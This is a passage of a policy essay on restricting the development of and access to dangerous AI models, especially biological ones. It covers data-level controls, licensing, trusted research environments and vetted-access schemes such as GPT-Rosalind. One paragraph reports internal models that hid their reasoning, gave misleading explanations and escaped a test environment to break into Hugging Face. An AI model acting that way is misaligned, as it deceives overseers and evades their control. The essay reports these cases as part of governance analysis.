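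If a developer could show all this, it would prove only that refusing makes little difference. Many people would still blame someone who knowingly supplied a dangerous tool, even if someone else was about to supply it. Reviewers who accept this view would give the objection less weight than it has in the calculation.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

If each of ten developers builds a dangerous model because the other nine might, their prediction comes true even though all ten would have preferred that nobody build one. Developers can end up with a similar result even when they are not worried about each other.

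Suppose ten developers each consider building a model that would do more harm than good. They judge it independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would be beneficial. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With twenty developers it is 88%. One mistake is enough for the model to be built. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of many people can act alone, so the most optimistic of them decides for everybody.

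The curse gives each developer a reason to distrust its own decision to build. If others have considered the same idea and rejected it, their refusals are evidence that it is a bad one, and a developer who goes ahead should be able to say what the others missed. Developers seldom know about each other's refusals, because nobody publishes a decision not to build a model. The anonymised registry of decisions that Hanke and colleagues propose would help developers learn about them.

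A shared decision helps more. If the same ten developers agreed to build only when a majority approved, six of them would have to make the same mistake. If their mistakes were independent, the chance of that would be about 1 in 7,000. Real developers read the same papers and rely on the same tests, so their mistakes are not independent. That makes a majority vote less reliable than in this calculation, but it also weakens the curse.

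The opposite error occurs when any one person can block a project. Hanke and colleagues do not say what happens if the two reviewers they want for each case disagree. Suppose each reviewer is independently wrong 10% of the time. If one objection is enough to stop a model, the pair will wrongly stop 19% of the good models and let through 1% of the bad ones. If both have to object, those percentages swap. For models that could cause a pandemic, it seems better to let one objection block the project, at least until a third reviewer has looked at it.

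### Displacement to laxer places

A developer whose project is refused may also take it elsewhere. Hanke and colleagues warn that slow or inconsistent compulsory reviews could push developers towards countries or institutions with poor oversight, increasing the overall risk. An outright refusal gives a developer an even stronger reason to leave.

Whether refusing to build a model reduces harm depends on how likely the project is to move elsewhere and how much more dangerous it would be there. If 30% of refused projects moved and became three times as dangerous, the expected harm would be 0.3 × 3, or 90% of what it would have been without the refusals, so refusing would help slightly. If they became four times as dangerous, the expected harm would rise to 120%, and refusing would do more harm than good.

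A small academic model may need only a few people and some rented computing power, so it is easier to move abroad than a project that depends on a public grant, controlled data or a very large number of chips. A project may not have to leave the country, though. The 2026 American policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow the same procedures for laboratory research, so a scientist who loses a federal grant could look for a private one.

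The risk of displacement is a good reason to make reviews quick, use the same criteria in different countries, and bring private funders into the system, but it is a weaker reason to approve a particular model. If reviewers approved every project whose developers threatened to move it, they would have no standards left, and the developers least concerned about safety would be the most willing to make the threat.

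### Whether defenders need the model first

Some people argue that developers should build a dangerous model because attackers will eventually have one. They say the people who repair software or develop vaccines need the model's abilities before attackers get them, so that they can prepare.

Building a model early and giving it only to defenders can shorten the time that attackers have an equal model while defences are incomplete. Suppose that attackers will have such a model in four months whatever the developer does, and that defenders need twelve months with the model to finish their preparations. If the developer builds it now, defenders will be exposed for eight months. If the developer refuses, and defenders can start only when the other model appears, they will be exposed for twelve. Building first therefore removes four months of exposure, provided that the defenders' copy does not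 leak or help attackers get theirs sooner.

Giving defenders early access works best when they can finish before attackers catch up. If repairing a group of software flaws takes three months and attackers are six months behind, defenders can repair all of them in time. But defenders also need time to deliver the repairs, because a published repair can show attackers where the flaw is before users install the update. According to Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users and turned them into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

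Biological defence is usually slower, and a four-month lead would cover only a small part of the time needed to turn a vaccine target into a vaccine. For many biological models, getting the model first therefore helps defenders much less than it might seem, unless they can prepare quickly, for example by updating the list of sequences that DNA suppliers screen for.

The argument supports building a model only for people who will use it defensively and can keep it secure. If such people exist, there may be an adequate safeguard, and if their work would save many lives, the benefits are not few. Hanke and colleagues' rule would then not recommend against building the model. If nobody can keep the model secure, attackers may get the defenders' copy and erase the lead that was supposed to justify building it.

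## Limiting development to trusted institutions

A model that is too dangerous for most developers to build may still be worth building if somebody can keep it secure. Restricted development limits who may train such a model or have what is needed to train it, while restricted release limits who may use it afterwards. The difference matters most when several groups could build the same model. Even if one company checks its customers carefully, a rival can train an equivalent model and post it online unless it cannot get the training data.

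A government that limits who can build a model must also decide who can use it. Otherwise, a national laboratory permitted to train a model on data about dangerous viruses could give a copy to every university that asked.

### Data, computing power, weights and licences

Developers need data, computing power and code to train a model, as well as weights if they build on someone else's model. Governments can restrict any of these or require developers to hold a licence.

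Controlling computing power is a practical way to restrict the largest models, which need huge numbers of specialised chips. In *AI Regulation*, Avin proposes that companies renting out computing power check who their customers are and refuse developers on a sanctions list. He expects his rules to affect fewer than 1% of developers. He mentions a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in training, which even its proposers call a crude measure of danger. A specialised biological model can need far fewer calculations, so a limit written for language models would probably miss it.

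Controlling weights and code stops outsiders from skipping most of the work of building a model, but only while both stay private, and a competent group can eventually write its own code. Data is harder to replace, at least in biology. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that computing and programming are now widely available, whereas producing biological data still takes money and expertise. Restricting data would do little to limit a model's hacking skills, which come from ordinary training in coding and reasoning, so for general-purpose models a government would have to rely more on chip controls and licences.

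Avin's blueprint shows how licensing might work. Low-risk models would be exempt, and training a very-high-risk model would be a serious crime. To train anything in between, a developer would need permission from a national regulator or a recognised peer-review process. The developer would then train a small version, give it to outside evaluators, and repeat this while scaling up, stopping if the model showed unexpected dangerous behaviour. Avin marks most of what this would require as "not started", including the law to create the regulator and the police capacity to find unlicensed training.

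The United States has come close to licensing AI models, though mostly finished ones. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it limited who could work with the models inside the company as well as who could buy access. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, and it shut both models down for everyone for more than two weeks. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* objects that the government had no public process or criteria for such an order. In October the government still had not published its framework for advanced models, and *The Many Open Questions About the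 Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers as an open question. It is hard for developers to prepare for a licence without knowing what they must show to get one.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for restricting data. It proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which rank data by how much it is expected to help a model gain a capability of concern. A companion paper by Bloomfield and colleagues defines the levels more fully and matches each with controls. Each level adds to the controls of the level below.

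| Level | Data it covers | Condition for access | Main technical controls added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Audit logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour, a record of the user's stated intent |
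| BDL-2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or evade diagnostic tests | Accredited identity | Physical security keys, hidden marks that help trace leaked copies |
| BDL-3 | Data linking viruses likely to infect humans with transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion or resistance to treatment | Approval of the particular use | A secure research environment, decoy records, checks on how the user types and moves the cursor |
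| BDL-4 | Data on changes that make potential human pandemic viruses more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Screening in advance | A secure research environment with facial recognition and a record of where data came from |

The biggest step between levels is from data on a virus's sequence to data on its function. The genome sequence of a bat coronavirus alone belongs at BDL-1. Measurements of how its proteins attach to human cells belong higher, and evidence that particular mutations would make a human pandemic virus spread better belongs at the top. The numbering resembles laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems do not correspond, so work in a level 3 laboratory does not necessarily produce BDL-3 data.

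Some of the controls are not ready. Hidden marks are hard to preserve when someone edits the data. Hardware that keeps data masked while researchers analyse it could be even harder to perfect, and Bloomfield and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to keep the data masked durably.

The proposed rules would apply only to newly created data. People have already copied the existing data, so closing the original databases would mainly inconvenience scientists who follow the rules. Bloomfield and colleagues also want to preserve the benefits of open data, which speeds up discovery and lets scientists check each other's work. Nathan Labenz, who interviews the co-author Jassi Pannu in *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, says the restrictions would affect an estimated 1% of data. Because the rules would not cover old data, some dangerous material would stay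 online, including, as Labenz points out, the smallpox genome.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would handle the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists could appeal. The rules would cover privately funded scientists too, unlike most American research oversight. If Congress moved slowly, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could start with rules for the scientists it funds.

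Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older policies for relying on the vague phrase "reasonably anticipated", yet they use the same phrase to define levels 1 to 4. They expect the Board to fix this by naming virus families, properties and quantities of data.

### Research environments that data never leaves

At BDL-3 and BDL-4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send in code to run on the data there, and only results that passed a check could leave the system.

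An approved researcher who wants to train a model to forecast immune escape would first sign an agreement limiting the work to a stated purpose. The training would run on isolated machines that accept no connections from the internet, and the operator would log each job. Before anything leaves these machines, a reviewer would check it for dangerous sequences and usable laboratory instructions. Weights trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay on the machines.

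Health researchers already work this way. OpenSAFELY, which started in 2020, lets them analyse clinical records without seeing the private data. Pannu says the records cover 95% of the British population. The National COVID Cohort Collaborative runs a similar system in the United States. Bloomfield and colleagues take both as evidence that the method can support useful analysis by many researchers, but they acknowledge that this evidence does not cover training large AI models.

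The record of health data platforms is also a weaker precedent than it looks. A health platform mainly has to stop patients' identities from leaking, and a table of averages can be useful without revealing them. A model trained on pathogen data could be dangerous even if nobody could extract any of the original records from it. Checking the output therefore cannot make the weights safe to hand over, so the environment has to host the model for as long as anyone needs it. Hosting and training both require expensive computing, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform that small laboratories could use for a fee.

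### CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine

CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, is planning access controls for a system it has barely begun to build. Its Pandemic Preparedness Engine would use AI agents to connect data and tools for every stage of vaccine development, from tracking new pathogens to seeking regulatory approval. Carter and Olsen write in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that funders have usually dealt with biosecurity risks only after someone has developed the technology.

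CEPI has planned from the start to manage access to both the Engine's data and its tools. Managed access is also meant to protect human genomes, clinical records and companies' designs. CEPI will need contracts with its closest partners to protect that material anyway, and it can add biosecurity terms to the same contracts. It also plans to distribute the data across separate sites, assess each model before adding it, and use an AI agent to watch the system for signs of misuse. CEPI has asked RAND to work out how someone might misuse the Engine, and the findings should show which protections matter most.

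The hard part will be admitting responsible users everywhere, quickly, during an outbreak. At a workshop that CEPI and the World Health Organization's African office held in Nairobi in March 2026, participants said that decisions about whom to trust must account for local context, and that the people overseeing those decisions must be representative. CEPI plans to write objective criteria in advance, which should help, but nobody yet knows whether the checks would stay both strict and fast when many countries needed access at once.

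### What an institution should have to show

None of these proposals fully defines who should count as trusted, but together they suggest that an institution should have to show a legitimate purpose, the competence to do the work safely, security against theft, control over its own staff, and accountability to someone outside. A serious failure on any of these should be enough to refuse approval. For example, a laboratory with excellent scientists and a worthy aim should not be allowed to develop a dangerous model if the weights could easily be stolen.

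Reviewers can judge a team's purpose and competence fairly well from its project plan, record and biosecurity training, but its security is harder to establish. Labenz describes a general consensus that China could probably steal model weights from the leading AI companies if determined to. Pannu answers that states are not her main concern with pandemic viruses, because a state would struggle to protect its own population without anyone noticing. She worries more about terrorist groups and lone attackers, and thinks that even minor barriers would hinder them. Her argument is a good reason not to require protection against every intelligence service before allowing any work on viruses. It does not apply to models that can hack, because a state can aim them at a chosen target.

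An institution's own staff are already past most of its defences. The Belfer Center counts insiders among the threats that can weaken barriers to biological misuse. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest monitoring for unusual downloads, such as those in the week before an employee leaves. Such monitoring works only if the institution will investigate its own senior people, which is one reason for outside accountability. Bloomfield and colleagues also want an overseer that is neither hostile to scientists nor made up of the people who fund them, and they criticise arrangements in which NIH both funds and oversees research.

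The number of approved institutions matters as well as their quality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has a 1% chance a year of leaking its copy of a model, independently of the others. With 10 institutions, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 10%. With 50, it is nearly 40%. This is a reason to keep the list short, although doing so is unfair to everyone left off it.

A shared research environment eases the conflict, because 50 institutions can use a single copy of the model. It would also be a very attractive target, and an attacker could hijack staff accounts at any of the 50. One well-guarded copy still seems better than 50 unevenly guarded ones, as long as users cannot extract the weights.

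### Models that stay inside a company

AI companies already keep some of their strongest models to themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that performed noticeably better than its released models on many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that employees used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it, and described it as one of many exploratory versions it trains during normal research. The company had become less confident in its risk assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

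A model kept for internal use resembles restricted development, since one organisation builds it and outsiders have no access, but nobody approved that organisation to build it. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably be on most governments' lists of capable developers, but they appointed themselves and largely judge their own performance.

On 24 November 2026, Axios, citing more than two dozen people, reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether some internal models could be released safely. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, they described models that hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations, and tests in which the models were difficult or even impossible to control. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that employees were debating whether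 to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the problems could be fixed.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if that hurt its own interests. Business Today reports that it also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security.

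Anonymous accounts cannot show how many employees share these doubts, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. Those who spoke were also mainly concerned about losing control of the models, whereas restricted development mostly addresses deliberate misuse by people. But Anthropic's reply concedes the point relevant here, and OpenAI had already provided firmer evidence for it by acknowledging that two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A model can therefore harm people who never had access to it. An institution holding a dangerous model needs to control which systems the model can access, as well as who can use it.

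Most rules about release do not cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh 2026, Brennan Center for Justice) argues that safeguards must cover these uses too. The legal research group LawAI considers companies' voluntary reports insufficient and calls for mandatory reporting of incidents. Such reports would inform a regulator only after the damage. Requiring companies to show adequate security before training, as Avin's licence would, could prevent some of it. The Belfer Center notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal system for requiring secure weights or outside audits.

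### The case for open science

Many scientists would object that restricted development undermines the openness that research depends on. The essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* argues that if more people with different expertise can study AI models, more can find and counter threats, as has happened in cybersecurity. The argument is weaker for a pandemic virus than for software, because publishing a way to make a virus more transmissible does not produce a vaccine. The data levels would also leave nearly all biological data open, so they would hinder science much less than a general move away from openness would.

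Academic careers pose a more practical problem. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, explains that these committees reward open code and published weights. They took years to recognise open-source software as an achievement, and most would give little credit for a model that outsiders can use only through a controlled service. The scientist would also have to maintain that service. Public funding for shared research environments would address the maintenance burden. Funders and universities would have to address the lack of credit by counting controlled access as a contribution.

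Restrictions could also delay the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) notes that a scientist shared the first genome of the virus openly on 10 January 2020, two months before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Laboratories soon measured how the virus attached to human cells, and vaccine makers used the early results. BDL-3 or BDL-4 might cover this sort of data. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during an outbreak. For COVID-19, however, an expert panel would have had to grant the exception before anyone knew how serious the disease was. A better exception would take effect automatically, perhaps when a laboratory confirms human infections with a previously unknown virus. The panel could reimpose restrictions later.

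Withholding research can reveal its importance. In the 1940s, physicists agreed to hold back papers on nuclear fission. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* recounts that Soviet physicists noticed the missing papers, took them as confirmation that nuclear weapons were a serious prospect, and pressed Moscow harder to act. Published rules covering a whole class of data would avoid such a sudden silence. But an attacker could still learn from them which data its owners consider most valuable, so data at the highest level needs real security.

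### Who gains power from the restrictions

Approving a few institutions to build powerful models gives power to those institutions and to whoever approves them. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to tighten control of frontier AI because the security risks are real. He fears that blindly trusting this process would put the technology in the hands of intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees, and he wants security measures that distribute some of the power. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues similarly oppose creating a regulator that someone could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies.

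The objection is much weaker for pathogen data than for general-purpose models. A laboratory with exclusive access to measurements of dangerous viruses gains an advantage in one branch of science. The few companies allowed to train the best general-purpose models could gain an advantage in almost every industry, and they would have an incentive to tell the regulator that newcomers are unsafe.

Avin would limit this advantage by giving a developer exclusive control of its model for only some years. Auditors would then reassess the model. If they no longer considered it dangerous, it would become open source. If they still did, ownership would pass to a national body or an international consortium. The time limit is valuable because a restriction would otherwise tend to last as long as its beneficiaries could defend it. But handing a dangerous model to a national body moves the power from a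 company to a state, and Avin's blueprint does not address what governments might do with models for national security. An international consortium would be safer in this respect, though he lists no such body as ready to take over a model.

Having no formal process would not keep power dispersed either. Rasser argues that without one, companies can determine what the government does through private, unverified claims. He thinks this happened in June 2026, when Amazon's chief executive passed his researchers' findings about Anthropic's models to the Treasury secretary. Rasser proposes a review agency created by statute, with protections against capture by industry. Such an agency would also need published criteria and an independent appeal process, because a company that lost its licence to train models might not survive until a change of government.

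## How access for vetted users is structured

If a developer judges each outside request to use a dangerous model separately, decisions are slow and applicants can't tell what would get them admitted. Carter and Butchello (2026) propose a common scheme in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative with input from more than 30 experts. As in any managed access system, the checks tighten as the risk rises, but here they also depend on whether the user wants a copy of the model or only wants to use it.

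### Four risk levels and two kinds of access

The developer first assigns its tool to one of four risk levels, based on how far someone could misuse its abilities. For each level, the table shows Carter and Butchello's example of a tool and who may have it.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
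| 2 (low) | A broad biological foundation model that nobody has validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Designs versions of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity, and probably would not work for other viruses | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on what different variants do | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

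At level 2 and above, a user who accepts API access instead of the full model faces only the checks required for full-model access at the level below. A developer that hosts the model can monitor users and cut them off, so it needs to know less about them at the start. Some of the experts thought even a basic check would make it harder for bots and AI agents to use a tool unsupervised.

Lighter checks on API users make sense only if somebody is monitoring use. Carter and Butchello accept that many biosecurity monitoring methods are underdeveloped, and a university group may have nobody to read the logs. A developer in that position would do better to apply the checks in the stricter column to its API users as well.

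Few developers can commission a full risk assessment, so Carter and Butchello suggest that they think through how someone might misuse the tool and then consider three factors that may raise its risk level. The factors are training or validation on new experimental data, the ability to produce working designs unlike anything in nature, and usefulness across many organisms.

A rating can go out of date. The level 2 example resembles Evo 2 before researchers used that model to design working bacteriophages. A result like that would be a reason to raise the level, but by then many people could have the weights. For broad models, it seems safer to start with an API and release the weights later if tests go well. Carter and Butchello expect others to refine the levels. Yassif wrote in early 2026 that the Nuclear Threat Initiative would next define the levels more clearly and help build a platform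 to demonstrate managed access.

### What code, training data and weights give a user

A developer can release the three parts of the full model separately. The code contains the model's architecture and algorithms. It may be enough for a journal's reviewers to judge what is new about the work, but it can't make useful predictions until someone trains the model.

A competent user with the code, the training data and enough computing power can train an equivalent model. Withholding only the weights therefore works when training is too expensive for the people the developer is worried about, but those people can often afford to train small biological models. If the data is not public, restricting access to it also limits who can rebuild the model, which is the idea behind the Biosecurity Data Levels.

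The weights and code together are the finished model, ready to run.

Carter and Butchello would attach a licence to each copy of a model. At level 1, this could be an ordinary open-source licence. At level 2, users could share the model only with other identifiable, legitimate users, and at levels 3 and 4 they could not share it at all. For the riskier tools, they suggest asking users to sign the licence instead of clicking "I agree", or letting them work with the weights on a protected system that prevents downloading.

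### Legitimate users and legitimate uses

At level 2, the developer checks only that a person who wants the full model is real and connected to an organisation or group with a proper interest in biological tools. At level 3, the user also needs a reason for wanting the tool, and at level 4, they need a documented project that requires it.

Checking who someone is doesn't establish how they will use a model. A virologist with a long list of publications would pass every check on identity and standing, even if they planned to misuse the model. Someone without an employer or a degree may have an excellent use for it but no easy way to show that.

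Checking who the user is takes less work than checking what they will use a tool for. Once a platform has confirmed that someone works at a hospital, it can rely on that for many tools, whereas someone with scientific knowledge has to judge each new use. It is therefore reasonable to save detailed checks on use for the few most dangerous tools. Developers should also accept reasons for access besides new research. Carter and Butchello want them to treat peer review, reproducing a result and improving a tool as legitimate whenever possible.

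### What each check misses

Most of the checks come from companies that make DNA to order, which have long had to decide whom to supply. The table lists the main checks and the lowest level at which each would apply to a user who wants the full model.

| Check | Level | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check of email or phone | 2 | The contact details work | A stolen account or a disposable number |
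| Affiliation with an institution or relevant group | 2 | Some organisation has accepted the applicant | The applicant's intentions; invented companies with convincing websites |
| Government identity document, or a phone or video call | 3 | The applicant is probably who they claim to be | Intentions; good forgeries |
| Publications, a researcher ID or conference records | 3 | The applicant takes part in science | Honest newcomers, and industry scientists who do not publish |
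| Stated reason for using the tool | 3 | The purpose is plausible for this person | A well-informed liar |
| Training in preventing misuse | 3 | The applicant has met the rules | Anyone who plans to break them |
| Grant papers and proof of institutional oversight | 4 | Somebody else has examined the project | Self-funded work; a second, hidden use |
| Reference from a colleague who knows the project | 4 | The plans exist outside the application | A careless or complicit colleague |
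| Signed agreement | 2 | The user has accepted terms that the developer can enforce | Anyone who does not fear a lawsuit |

None of these checks reveals what a person intends, but together they make deception harder, because an attacker has to keep a false name, employer and project consistent with one another and leaves a trail in the process. This should stop many lone attackers, but it would do little against a state, which can supply a real laboratory, passport and grant.

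When a customer orders a risky sequence, DNA suppliers often want documents proving that the institution is legitimate and a signed approval from its biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello ask for less from users of AI tools because a tool produces only a design, which someone still has to make. They would add oversight for a tool connected to laboratory robots, since the robots could make what it designs.

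The hardest part of vetting is judging users the reviewer doesn't know. In slides for an April 2025 workshop, published as the National Academies' *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* (2025), the Nuclear Threat Initiative listed ways to establish the "identity or legitimacy of otherwise unknown users" among the key needs. The framework, nine months later, lists factors to consider and leaves the decision to the reviewer's good-faith judgment.

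### After a user is admitted

Checks at the start are not enough, because even an honest applicant may later change jobs, lose control of an account or start a different project. An API host can record every query. Several experts Carter and Butchello interviewed thought even counting queries and noticing unusual patterns would help, for example by picking out heavy users for a second identity check. The host could also flag requests that do not fit the tool's normal use, such as asking a general protein tool for designs related to a high-risk pathogen, and then question the user or withhold the result. A few experts suggested involving the police in serious cases.

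Monitoring logs may reveal unpublished research. One interviewee warned that some scientists may not even want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests will make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. A host should therefore decide in advance who can read the logs and how long to keep them.

The framework doesn't set an expiry date for access. An obvious rule for level 4 tools would be to end access when the approved project ends and make the user apply again for the next one. An API host can enforce that by closing the account, but a developer that has handed over the weights can only ask the user to delete them.

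Customers' duties can continue after they gain access. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which covers biological work with its mainline models, requires customers to report any change that makes their application out of date. They must also report any suspected unauthorised access or misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion and without a refund. This lets it act quickly in an emergency, but the terms provide no independent body to hear an appeal from a laboratory cut off by mistake.

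### Six case studies and the DNA screening data

Carter and Butchello began with six interviews about unnamed projects that had managed access or considered it. One foundation shares biological datasets after removing sequences that match known pathogens or toxins. It has mostly dealt with people it already knows, so it has not needed formal checks. A US national laboratory has three tiers of access. It has published some datasets and tools in full, will share its generative design systems with vetted collaborators, and lets outsiders use systems connected to experiments only in person and under supervision.

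A group at another American national laboratory restricts access even more tightly to its model, which forecasts epidemics from detailed data about the country's geography and population. Only the group can use it. Federal agencies send in scenarios, and the group runs them and explains the results in briefings. The drawbacks are that the computing power needed for each run limits how often the model can be used, and that few journals will publish results from a model other scientists cannot examine.

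Most interviewees thought their resources carried some risk, but many had judged this ad hoc. They also had little guidance on which controls suited which risk. The national laboratories had the computers, lawyers and staff to manage access, while the smaller organisations struggled with the cost.

The clearest biosecurity example of restricted access comes from Microsoft's study of how proteins disguised with AI can get past DNA synthesis screening. Publishing everything would have helped suppliers fix the weakness but also helped attackers exploit it. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) therefore announced tiered access to the study's data and tools.

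One of the six case studies appears to describe the same project. Its materials include code for disguising sequences, the disguised sequences with notes on whether they are likely to work, and records of which ones the screening caught. At the time of the interview, the organisation planned to give applicants more access the more thoroughly it had verified their identity, connection to the life sciences and reason for asking. Each user would sign a data agreement whose terms depended on the materials requested. The organisation expected to spend staff time on every applicant and perhaps to pay lawyers, including for advice on export controls.

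This is a good case for managed access because it's likely that few people need the material and that most of them, such as screening companies and biosecurity researchers, are easy to identify. A popular protein-design model would attract many more users whom the developers don't know.

### AlphaFold 3 and ESM3

The protein models AlphaFold 3 and ESM3 combine open and restricted access in different ways. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 through a hosted service, and lets users who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation download the weights. This arrangement matches level 2 of the framework fairly closely. EvolutionaryScale offers its ESM3 model through an API and openly provides a smaller model, ESM3-open, for academic research.

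An academic gets the full AlphaFold 3 but only ESM3-open, a reduced version of ESM3 trained without viral proteins. DeepMind depends more on its checks of users, because a dishonest user who passes them has a model that works on viruses. EvolutionaryScale needs to trust the people who download ESM3-open less, but honest virologists have to use the API or work without ESM3.

Developers adopt these arrangements partly for commercial reasons. Carter and Butchello note that companies weigh commercial interests and misuse together. A scientist at a drug company is no more likely to make a weapon than one at a university, so a rule that admits only non-commercial users mostly protects the developer's business. Such a rule can still reduce risk by limiting the number of copies, but a developer that cared only about misuse would choose a different test.

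### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI uses managed access for GPT-Rosalind, its commercial family of models for biology and drug research. It launched the models in April 2026 for qualified business customers in the United States, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. Part of the demand for such access comes from OpenAI's own safeguards. The company admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that they can create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

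OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by giving GPT-5.5 extra training in the life sciences and teaching it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) names trusted access as the main safeguard. Unlike OpenAI's widely available models, this one has no automated monitor that blocks unsafe answers in real time. OpenAI looks for misuse with classifiers, account-level warning signs and, where available, specialist reviewers. An approved user who got past the model's refusals could therefore receive a harmful answer before anyone noticed, so the decision to approve a user is unusually important.

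The next version, GPT-Rosalind-6, came out on 30 October 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model. It differs in what it will answer and who may use it. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, it refused 9.4% of questions, compared with 29.2% for Astra, and answered 78.3% correctly, compared with 63.3%. Since the weights are identical, the gap in correct answers presumably comes from the refusals.

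Approved scientists therefore get fewer refusals from version 6, a model that other people already use. Vetting them protects the public only as long as other users can't get around Astra's refusals, since anyone who does can get much of the same help without applying. Version 6 is also more cautious than version 5.5, which refused only 1.8% of the same questions.

### Who qualifies for GPT-Rosalind

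OpenAI approves organisations, and the organisations then choose individual users. During the preview, OpenAI's *Request access* set out three principles. The organisation had to do legitimate research with clear public benefit. It needed ways to report misconduct, controls against insider threats and a named person responsible for safety. It also had to limit access to people with an approved need and remove it promptly when the need ended. The person applying had to show government ID and give basic information about the business.

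In September OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026). The programme now has two tiers. Research is for frontier biological work and includes the newest model. Discovery is for everyday tasks such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and offers version 5.5 with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. Discovery customers need a further review to move up to Research, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. As in Carter and Butchello's scheme, OpenAI monitors customers with less approval more closely.

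API access needs separate approval and covers only internal tools. Customers may not share their credentials or build GPT-Rosalind into a product for outsiders. Otherwise, one approved company could give thousands of unvetted people access to the model's abilities.

### The biodefence programme

On 29 May 2026 OpenAI opened two further routes, described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. One gives selected US and allied government agencies access for public health and biodefence. The other sponsors developers who build defensive tools, for example to detect outbreaks early or screen DNA orders. The first partners included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the vaccine funder CEPI and Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders by what the sequences do.

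Universities, non-profits, small and medium-sized companies and other qualified teams anywhere can apply for free access to OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind API. Applicants describe their team, plan and budget, explain how they will share their results, and answer questions about biosecurity and access controls. OpenAI gives priority to projects with a clear plan for sharing their work widely.

No public authority set these terms. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* that OpenAI briefed the White House and several agencies. A little over a week earlier, President Trump had postponed an order that would have set up a government review of the most powerful models before release.

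OpenAI publishes its criteria but says little about how it applies them. Its application pages and the June system card don't give the number of applicants, refusals or revoked accounts. They also leave out how much evidence is enough, how OpenAI weighs a good purpose against weak security, and how often its monitoring has found misuse. OpenAI says in *Rosalind Biodefense Program* that it receives too many proposals to give detailed feedback on those it rejects. It has good reasons to keep some warning signs secret, since an attacker could learn to avoid them. Publishing totals would help an attacker much less, and it would let outsiders see whether the checks ever stop anyone.

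### One application from two people

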